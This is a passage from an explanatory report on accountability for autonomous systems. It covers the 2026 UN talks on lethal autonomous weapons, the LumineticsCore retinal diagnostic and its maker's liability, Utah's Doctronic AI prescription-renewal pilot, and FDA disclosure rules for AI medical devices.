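Existing law is a bigger obstacle. Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one, in the US, could lawfully receive such a notice today. Britain's committee can consider a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not ongoing. Australia's cannot review particular operations. Even in the US, the Pentagon briefs Congress on military cyber operations only once a quarter, though it must report within 48 hours on certain operations to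 kill or capture named individuals.

They also acknowledge that if the duty depends on the government's own finding about who was in command, a government can avoid it by never making the finding. They would therefore attach the duty to the authorisation itself. If a similar rule had covered Patriot, and commanders had authorised automatic mode when the invasion began on 20 March 2003, the notice would have been due on 23 March, too late for the Tornado but ten days before the F/A-18 was shot down.

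## The UN talks on autonomous weapons: accountability agreed, transparency disputed

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss common rules for autonomous weapons. They agreed early that people, not machines, must answer for what these weapons do, but they have not agreed that anyone must be able to explain what a weapon did. In September 2026 their expert group adopted a text that covers accountability but no longer mentions predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. In November governments gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding.

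### How the talks work

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, through separate protocols for particular kinds, such as mines and incendiary weapons. Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want another protocol. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text that all the others support. An adopted text has the agreement of the main military powers, but usually only after they have removed what they dislike.

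The parties first agreed to discuss the subject in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that informal annual meetings became a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The principle does not specify what governments must do to keep a person answerable, so the group still had to work that out.

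In 2023 the parties asked the group to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it during the talks.

### The draft of December 2025

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, characterises a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person sets its target parameters beforehand, or if an army uses it only against objects. Patriot in automatic mode would fit this description, though the draft allows governments to exclude some types of system later.

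The draft's main requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" means the amount of control can vary with the situation, since a ship's crew facing a dozen missiles cannot supervise each shot as closely as a team flying one drone over a town. Pakistan had explained to the group in September 2025 that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. It said control means being able to act on those decisions by starting, changing or stopping an attack.

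Suppose an army sends a drone to find and destroy enemy tanks in a valley. Under the draft, its government should do the following:

- Put the drone under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the drone may make by itself, for example three tanks in two hours.
- Prevent the drone from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning in flight that lorries count as tanks.
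- Make sure that someone can deactivate the drone in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.
- Keep it within a set perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Most of these limits are set before launch, so they are more realistic than expecting an operator to catch the drone's mistakes in the air. They also leave evidence, so if the drone flies on for five hours and hits a tractor, investigators can ask who set the time limit and why it failed.

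The accountability section begins with the 2019 principle and applies it to states, parties to a conflict and individuals. States "must ensure individual accountability" for the use of these weapons, partly by keeping them within a chain of command. States should provide understandable interfaces, instructions, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. The Patriot operators of 2003 needed all three, since one officer ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that they would fire. States must also have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may have broken the laws of war.

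The word "internal" means that the state whose forces fired the weapon asks the questions and passes judgement. The draft gives victims no right to an answer and does not require that an outside body see the evidence. Even so, Russia later called the investigation clause an attempt to interfere in states' domestic affairs and asked the group to delete it. Pakistan replied that the clause does not prescribe any institution or procedure and leaves those choices to each state. Pakistan was right about the text, which also means that the clause requires little of states.

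### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

The December draft did not require weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable or explainable. An earlier version had used these terms, and the chair restored them in his draft of June 2026. They were in a paragraph about ensuring people understand a weapon's capabilities and limits.

The drone in the valley is predictable if the commander can foresee that it will attack tanks and leave tractors alone, and reliable if it does so every time. As with the linen carts, its traceability depends on the records it keeps, and its explainability depends on whether people can follow its reasons.

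The group debated the paragraph at length on 2 September 2026. The UN's transcripts of these meetings are automatic and unofficial, so they are a better guide to the delegates' arguments than to their exact words. Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the terms (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). It argued that people have to judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful, and that they can do this only if the weapon behaves predictably and consistently. After an attack, states have to investigate it and hold individuals accountable, which Pakistan considered impossible without traceability and explainability. On this view, the terms connect the rules on human control with the rules on accountability, and deleting them would weaken both.

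Several other countries supported the terms at a later sitting, according to the UN transcript. Mexico argued that they provide the understanding on which human control and accountability depend. Peru wanted to keep predictability and reliability and add the traceability and explainability of a weapon's effects, to ensure that armies obey the laws of war. Ukraine backed the existing paragraph and called it common sense, because any responsible user or commander must want a predictable and reliable weapon. Ukraine's support is notable because it is fighting a war in which both sides use AI in their drones, so it has more reason than most countries to resist rules that would handicap its forces.

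Russia objected that nobody had made clear what the concepts meant or how states would apply them. It offered to help define them but would not accept them undefined. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21, reports that India and Israel made similar complaints. The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham proposed definitions based on existing usage in AI and robotics. Traceability, for instance, would mean recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. The complaint about vagueness was therefore a reason to define the words rather than remove them. The US directive on autonomous weapons already requires technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain, so at least one major military power thinks such words are clear enough to use.

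Türkiye raised the more substantial problem that nobody can realistically expect absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan agreed and said it was not asking for that. Australia had already suggested a way to deal with this. It noted that the terms have separate technical meanings and argued that what matters is whether a weapon is predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement, so it supported adding a qualifier such as "adequately". Singapore agreed and said France did too.

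The chair had just removed "adequate" from the paragraph because delegations found it ambiguous. Without a qualifier, the paragraph seemed to require perfection, but adding one would let each army decide for itself what was adequate. The Australian version still seems better than nothing, because an army that had to judge its drone adequately predictable would need some basis, such as test results, which an investigator could later ask to see.

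### Britain's point about "traceable"

The British delegate said that in technical work, "traceable" generally means that an AI system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic of its decisions can be reconstructed. She pointed out that the term is easily misunderstood to mean that investigators can trace a weapon's act back to the person accountable for it.

Britain was right about this. A complete record might show that the drone mistook the tractor's exhaust pipe for a gun barrel, but only records of human decisions would show who had approved the drone for use in farming country. A government could therefore meet a traceability requirement in full and still be unable to name anyone responsible.

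Britain's proposed remedy is less convincing. It suggested referring only to explainability because traceability is closely related to it, though it did not object to keeping both if the text linked them. But a weapon, like a linen cart, can have one without the other, and an explanation from the army that caused an accident is of little use if nobody can check it. Britain also wanted the paragraph to focus on explanations for the people who decide how to develop and use a weapon. They need to understand the weapon before an attack, but investigators need to know what happened during it. A good enough record would settle the dispute over what Patriot's operators saw before the F/A-18 shoot-down.

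Britain also suggested wording that would require a weapon to be "sufficiently" predictable, much as Australia did. Their positions were closer to Mexico's and Peru's than to Russia's, since all four would have kept some requirement that people be able to explain a weapon's behaviour.

### What the experts adopted

The group formally adopted its report on Friday 4 September, but the meeting actually ended in the early hours of Saturday. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice in which a meeting runs past its deadline but is recorded as finishing on time. The document list of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), shows that a revised draft had come out only the day before. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

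None of the four terms appears in the adopted report, according to 한겨레21, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also lists them as deleted. A weaker requirement replaced them. When in den Bosch presented the report a week later, he described measures to reduce risk that rest on people being able to understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This partly preserves predictability, since people can hardly understand the effects of a weapon whose behaviour they cannot foresee. It does not replace traceability, because a commander can understand a drone's likely effects before launch even if the drone keeps no record of what it does.

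In den Bosch also listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the agreed elements. Neither Human Rights Watch nor 한겨레21 reports that the group dropped the principle that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The table compares the report with the drafts of December 2025 and June 2026 on other points.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of an autonomous weapon | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |
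| Role of people | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | A ban on using them | No such ban |
| Number of attacks a weapon may make by itself | A limit | No such limit |
| Weapons that nobody can use lawfully | States should not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer them | No such clause |
| Changes to existing weapons that affect how they choose or attack targets | A review for compliance with the laws of war | No such clause |

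Losing the review clause matters because a weapon's software can change long after an army buys the weapon. A drone might pass its legal review and then receive an update that makes it worse at telling tanks from tractors. Ukraine had defended the clause as a safeguard against misuse, while Russia considered it unnecessary because any proper legal review would already cover such changes. Human Rights Watch adds that the final text no longer mentions design and development or ethical considerations. Many errors begin in design, as with Patriot's broad criteria for recognising missiles.

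Delegates disagreed over changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In the old order, "human" describes both nouns, whereas the new order could suggest that a machine may supply the control. Portugal and Pakistan were among those who wanted to keep the old order. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred it but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. If Greece is right, the practical difference may be small. Türkiye said for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon.

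Türkiye also said it understood the report not to require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. This reading protects manufacturers, but an outside investigator may need those things to find out why a weapon misidentified its target.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon now

Paragraph 25 of the report gives a new characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers any weapon, or group of weapons, and technological parts "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with lethal results and without "intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes and analyses this wording.

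Before the group adopted this wording, in den Bosch read out how it should be understood, according to a United Nations transcript of the last day. Under that reading, whether the rules cover a weapon depends on what it can do, whatever its designers meant it for. A manufacturer therefore cannot exempt a weapon by calling its autonomous mode a secondary function. Patriot would be covered even if its crew normally approved every shot.

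He also distinguished between a class of targets and a specific group. If the drone's commander orders it to attack any tank it finds, the drone chooses among them and the characterisation applies. If the commander has picked a particular formation of tanks, the characterisation apparently may not apply. The distinction makes some sense, because in the second case a person has looked at the actual targets. But by the time the drone arrives, the formation may have moved or a civilian lorry may have joined it, and the drone still has to choose what to hit.

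The legal scholar Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, sees a different problem with the words "operating together". The older wording covered only parts that a weapon needed to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. Modern forces link many sensors and computers in networks, and the sensor that spots a target may change from one attack to the next. On a literal reading, any of these sensors and computers might now be part of an autonomous weapon, and states might have to review them as weapons. The chair maintained that the new words mean the same as the old ones.

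A broad reading has some advantage for accountability. If a surveillance aircraft wrongly labels a bus as a troop carrier and a drone then destroys it, the people who approved the aircraft's software should have to explain themselves too. But people may not know in advance which parts of the network will take part in an attack, so they cannot review that exact combination beforehand. This makes records more important, yet the group removed the word "traceability".

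### Two more years

By September 2026, 76 states supported starting negotiations on a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch counts 70 of them as parties to the convention, or about 55 per cent of its members. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a majority is not enough to start negotiations.

The parties then held their Seventh Review Conference in November. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower plan from the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. Both plans aimed for a protocol that would bind the states that joined it.

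The conference adopted neither plan. On 21 November it gave the expert group a mandate to draw up an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the US and Russia. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026)).

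The Swiss view has some basis, because the group can now work on an instrument, not only a list of elements. But leaving the instrument's legal force undecided may affect its content. Governments might accept stricter wording in a text they expect to be voluntary, or weaken every clause in case it becomes binding. The September session suggests that weakening is more likely. Türkiye accepted the report only on the understanding that it created no new obligations, and said the group's work should not lead to a treaty.

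### Is existing law enough?

Russia holds that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies fully to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from soldiers, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Russia sees no convincing case for further restrictions and thinks these weapons could reduce harm in war. It agrees that humans must control them but wants each state to decide how.

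The US prefers voluntary norms to new prohibitions. In September it argued that several paragraphs misstated existing law or went beyond the group's mandate. It called the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects unclear, and thought the general duty to use weapons lawfully already covered it. Israel also objected to this clause. It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make an attack unlawful just because the weapon's effects were not foreseen, and that surprises are common in war.

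Israel's objection would be reasonable against a rule that made commanders guilty whenever something unexpected happened. The December draft was narrower, banning weapons only if users could not anticipate and limit the effects "as required by IHL". Austria protested that the clause reflected existing law and had been in the text for a long time without objections. If Austria was right, keeping the clause would have added little burden for law-abiding states. The United States answers that an inaccurate restatement of the law can create new duties by accident, which is a reason for careful drafting.

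The US pointed out that the law does sometimes depend on technology, since mines and incendiary weapons have special rules. This also supports the case for new rules on autonomous weapons, because governments wrote the special rules for weapons they thought the general rules did not cover well enough. Autonomous weapons are different enough to need their own rules in at least one respect. The general rules assume that an attacker can judge what an attack will do, which is harder with a weapon that chooses its own targets.

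Austria argues that a treaty would provide legal clarity and prevent differing national interpretations. It warned the parties in September that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", and it regretted the November outcome. According to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in 2023 that states conclude a treaty by 2026.

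In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots connects the treaty to accountability, arguing that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over weapons. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a commander who knowingly launches an uncontrollable weapon can be blamed for doing so. But rules on control would make such cases easier to judge. If a treaty limited a drone to a set area and time, investigators could check whether its commander had respected the limits. Under the general law alone, they would have to argue about whether the commander's precautions were reasonable. The coalition also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because biased software could make some groups more likely to be attacked.

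The case for a treaty is stronger on substance than on feasibility. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and the governments most opposed to one include some of the largest arms producers. To avoid the consensus rule, supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Russia considers any forum other than the convention counterproductive. The US, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and they might well stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too.

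## LumineticsCore: a diagnostic device whose maker accepts liability

Governments at the UN talks agreed that people must answer for what an autonomous weapon does, but did not agree on which people. The medical manufacturer Digital Diagnostics has settled that question in advance for its product LumineticsCore by accepting liability for the diagnosis. The software detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, without a specialist looking at the photographs.

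The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the device in April 2018 under its earlier name, IDx-DR. It was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to work without a clinician also interpreting the image. It does much the same job as the lung cancer program in Matthias's example.

### From photograph to referral

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with diabetes, who has never been diagnosed with retinopathy, visits her family doctor. The first three steps below follow the protocol in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

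1. A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye.
2. The software checks whether the photographs are good enough. After three failed attempts, the operator widens her pupils with drops and has three more.
3. Separate detectors search for the usual signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their outputs into a single result within seconds.
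4. The doctor receives one of two results, which Retinal Physician quotes. One is "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional". The other is negative, with advice to screen again in 12 months.
5. If the result is positive, an eye specialist examines her. If it is negative, she goes home.

No clinician judges the image before the device gives its result. A specialist checks a positive result before anyone treats the patient, so a false positive leads to an unnecessary appointment. After a negative result, it may be a year before anyone looks at the patient's retinas.

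The trial used a locked version of the software, which did not learn from the patients it tested, so Matthias's argument about machines that rewrite their own rules in use does not apply. The maker could not predict which patients the software would misdiagnose, but it could measure how often that would happen, which makes liability much easier to accept.

### The pivotal trial

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites in 2017. The staff who took the photographs had never done so before and received four hours of training.

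The researchers compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin. Certified photographers took three-dimensional images covering more than twice as much of the retina as the images given to the software, along with scans of retinal thickness. Three experienced readers graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the software's results. The comparison was demanding because the readers had better images and more expertise.

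The maker paid for the trial, and its founder, Michael Abràmoff, led it. To limit the conflict of interest, an outside firm held the software and the results and denied the maker access to both until the data were final.

Among the 819 people with complete results, the software identified 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it detects, was 87.2 per cent after a statistical adjustment. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears, was 90.7 per cent. It obtained usable images from 96.1 per cent of the people whom the reading centre had graded.

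The sensitivity estimate beat the trial's goal of 85 per cent, but its margin of error ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent. Abràmoff and colleagues note that eye specialists scored between 33 and 73 per cent against the same grading scale in earlier studies, though with different patients. Most of the cases the software missed were less severe. It caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed that their sight was under threat, and 47 of 51 when thickness scans were also counted.

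A patient who tests negative may still have other eye problems. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. The maker did not design it to find glaucoma, but a specialist examining the same patients might have noticed the enlargement.

### Missed cases and false alarms in 1,000 patients

The number of errors these rates produce depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. For *N* patients and prevalence *p*, the expected number of missed cases is *N* × *p* × (1 − sensitivity), and the expected number of false alarms is *N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

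Partway through the trial, the researchers began seeking out patients with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases. Of the 500 patients they recruited in the ordinary way, 97 (about 19 per cent) had the disease. The table uses 20 per cent, and 10 per cent for a healthier group.

| Per 1,000 patients with usable images | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 100 |
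| Detected | 174 | 87 |
| Missed | 26 | 13 |
| False alarms | 74 | 84 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 70% | 51% |

A clinic would have to test about 1,040 people to get 1,000 usable sets of images. The other 40 or so would still need to be examined another way.

Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the eye examinations that doctors recommend. If those who skip them are as likely to have the disease as those who don't, the present system would miss more than 100 of the 200 people with the disease, even if specialists made no mistakes, compared with the 26 the device would miss. The device is therefore likely to find more disease, provided that patients who test positive go on to see a specialist.

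### Evidence since the trial

Newer research focuses more on access to screening and rival products than on how often LumineticsCore is wrong in everyday use. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a technical paper that reviews earlier work, cites a randomised trial called ACCESS in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100 per cent. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports three trials of a competing device, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the device's maker, and the trials were controlled studies rather than a record of routine use.

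The maker says that more than 1,000 clinics have the device, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review. Yet routine use produces little evidence about missed cases, because specialists normally examine only the patients who test positive. A clinic can count its false alarms from the specialists' letters. To count its misses, it would have to send a sample of patients with negative results for examination too. A maker that accepts liability for missed cases should want that sample, and regulators could require it. (The next section covers what makers must disclose.)

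### What the maker answers for

The same review calls the maker's contractual acceptance of liability "innovative but exceptional". The maker says it is responsible for the diagnosis, while the clinician is responsible for using the device as its label directs and for following up on the result.

| What goes wrong | Who answers |
|---|---|
| The software misses retinopathy in photographs that passed its own quality check. | The maker |
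| The clinic tests her even though a specialist has already diagnosed retinopathy, which is outside the authorised use. | The clinic |
| The result is positive, but nobody refers her. | The clinic |
| She has glaucoma, which the device does not look for. | Probably neither, unless the clinic told her that the test covered it |

This division is sensible. A family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't catch the software's mistake, and blaming her for it would make her a moral crumple zone. The maker knows the error rate and can lower it. Britain's law on driverless cars rests on the same reasoning. The American Medical Association also holds that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses and carry insurance, but the policy serves doctors' interests and does not bind the courts.

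The maker's promise is contractual, so it binds only the maker and the clinic. The patient did not sign the contract and could still sue the clinic, which would then try to recover the money from the maker. The amount recovered would depend on the contract's wording and on how much money the maker had. Insurance helps if the maker is short of money, but only up to the policy's limits.

Courts have had little chance to test such arrangements, and Digital Diagnostics' promise seems to be untested too. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, was asked whether the company behind an AI prescriber would be responsible in the way a doctor is. She said courts "have not worked that out", mostly because nobody has asked them to, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

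If the woman lost her sight after two negative results, she would also need evidence that the signs were already visible in her photographs. According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, the software sends its result straight to the patient's health record. That record would prove what the result was, but only the photographs could show whether it was wrong.

### Tools that only assist

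A clinician who uses an assistive tool makes the final judgement and is normally responsible for it. For example, a program might mark a suspicious spot on a chest scan, and a radiologist then decides what it is and signs the report. AJMC (2026) reports that physicians are often held responsible in malpractice cases involving AI, even when the software's output was flawed, though hospitals can also be liable.

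That is fair if the radiologist has the time and skill to disagree with the program. It is less fair if she has 20 seconds per scan. A maker also has a financial reason to call its product assistive, since the label moves liability to the doctor. Whether a tool really is assistive should therefore depend on what the clinician does with each result. (A later section covers experiments on how well people catch a machine's errors.)

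### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing a system that starts as an assistive tool and is supposed to become autonomous in stages. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions, and the service began in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents it as the country's first state-approved programme of its kind.

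A patient proves her identity and uploads a picture of her pill bottle. The software checks a national pharmacy database, and she answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, the software can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers her to a doctor. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the software can renew 192 drugs, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, but not controlled substances.

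The case for the trial is that doctors are scarce. All but five Utah counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking medicine they need.

The review plan is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite the word "Draft" in its title.

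| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, afterwards |

Doctronic's founders have described the plan differently from the agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, which would be stricter. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the second phase would sample only 10 per cent of cases, which would be less strict. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the terms may have changed.

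The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one patient per drug, and too few to reveal rare mistakes. If the software made a dangerous error for one patient in 200, there would be a 29 per cent chance (0.995²⁵⁰) that none of the first 250 patients would be affected. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review in such trials becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, but it could also be said of LumineticsCore. The stronger objection is that the Utah trial removes the doctor on much weaker evidence than LumineticsCore had.

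### What Utah reported

Results from the first five months came out in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97 per cent of the recommendations.

The method behind the 97 per cent figure favoured the software. Doctronic sought a second opinion only when the first doctor doubted a renewal, so that opinion could raise the score but not lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so they might have missed a dangerous symptom that it had failed to ask about. In the LumineticsCore trial, by contrast, independent readers worked from better images than the software had. Utah has since begun an independent review.

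In the other 28 per cent of cases, the software did not approve the renewal, and doctors considered 31 per cent of those decisions overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save patients trouble, but it would probably also let through more renewals that a doctor should have stopped.

Doctronic also cites a 99.2 per cent match with human clinicians. That figure comes from a study, co-written by both founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals. It refers to agreement on treatment; the leading diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent of cases.

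The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. These results come from the phase in which a doctor approved every renewal. Doctors were still doing so in July, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), although the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. The results therefore describe an assistive tool and provide little evidence of how safe the autonomous one would be.

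### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance covering the AI itself. "We will take the risk," Oskowitz told IT Brief UK. The agreement with the state has no clause requiring insurance, but it does require adequate financial resources and leaves patients free to seek any legal remedy against the company. Utah later had the terms and conditions updated to clarify liability, according to state slides.

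Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division also will not discipline doctors who serve only as the named prescriber on a renewal and have no contact with the patient. This spares them punishment for decisions they did not make, but it also lets a prescription carry the name of someone who never considered it. The waiver does not cover lawsuits, so a patient might still sue the named doctor.

The agreement gives officials more transparency than it gives patients. Doctronic must log every decision point, report to the state monthly, and tell patients and pharmacists that they are dealing with AI. But the agreement exempts the software from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The state's slides mention later improvements to the record requirements.

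Doctors had little say at the start. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every refill. The two have since set up a joint working group.

LumineticsCore needed a trial that satisfied the FDA, whereas Doctronic needed a waiver from one state, because it regards its software as practising medicine, which states regulate, and not as a medical device. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and the agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

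In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Nolla Health may use AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

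A draft law that Utah published on 24 November would replace such one-off agreements with general rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterwards. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review". Meaningful review means that a provider evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient.

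By that test, Doctronic's software is assistive in phase 1, looks directive in phase 2 and would be autonomous for most patients in phase 3. LumineticsCore would probably count as autonomous from its first use. The draft would also hold the company liable as a healthcare provider, with no protection from malpractice claims. If the legislature passes it in 2027, a patient harmed by a wrong renewal would no longer have to rely on a founder's promise to take the risk.

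## What makers of AI medical devices must disclose, and what they do disclose

Doctors can look up how often LumineticsCore misses retinopathy because its maker published the trial, but they cannot count on finding such figures for every AI device. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most came through the "510(k)" route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. American law requires makers to give the FDA their evidence and, in most cases, to provide a summary for the public. But most AI-specific expectations, such as describing the patients in the training data, are only advice.

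### Rules and recommendations

The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), gives advice on disclosure and also cites the binding rules. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation that makers are free to ignore.

| Subject | What makers must do | What the FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Meet the general labelling rules for medical devices | State that the device uses AI, how automated it is, what data the maker used to develop and test it, and all known limitations |
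| Identification | Give most devices a unique identifier, and a new one for each new version | Put the version and date on a "model card" |
| Public summary | Explain the basis of the FDA's decision in enough detail | Describe the type of model, the datasets, the patients' demographics, the uncertainty of the results and plans for updates |
| After sale | Report deaths and serious injuries that the device caused or may have contributed to | Monitor performance and tell users the results |

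A 510(k) summary must explain why the FDA found the device equivalent to an older one, but not whether it works for a particular hospital's patients. A summary could meet this requirement without giving the ages of the people in the test. The FDA acknowledges that the public has "consistently called for additional information" about its decisions and about how makers design and validate these devices.

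### The principles shared with Canada and Britain

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles on transparency. The MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) defines transparency as the degree to which makers clearly communicate appropriate information about a device to relevant audiences. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, "logic", meaning the basis for a result.

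The regulators organise their advice around six questions: who needs the information, why, what they need, where it should appear, when, and how to communicate it. The audience includes hospital administrators, payers, and patients whose doctors use the device. Makers should describe known failures, patient groups poorly represented in the data, and situations in which the device will receive data unlike those used to develop it. A warning may work best on the screen during a risky step, when the user can act on it.

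These are sensible aims, but the regulators offer them only as "considerations". Unlike the draft of IEEE 7001, the principles have no levels that an assessor could score, so a maker could endorse all of them and still publish very little. The definition also omits the word "honest", which Winfield and colleagues include in theirs, although laws on device labelling still apply.

### A model card for an invented device

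A model card is a short, structured description of an AI model. The FDA's draft includes an example designed to be easy for non-technical readers to follow. The table condenses the example's fields and fills them in for PneumoFlag, an invented program that flags chest X-rays that may show pneumonia.

| Part of the card | Main fields | PneumoFlag |
|---|---|---|
| Device information | Name, version, date, model architecture | PneumoFlag 2.1, March 2026, convolutional neural network |
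| Regulatory status (omitted from the public summary) | Authorisation status, file number | Invented, so none |
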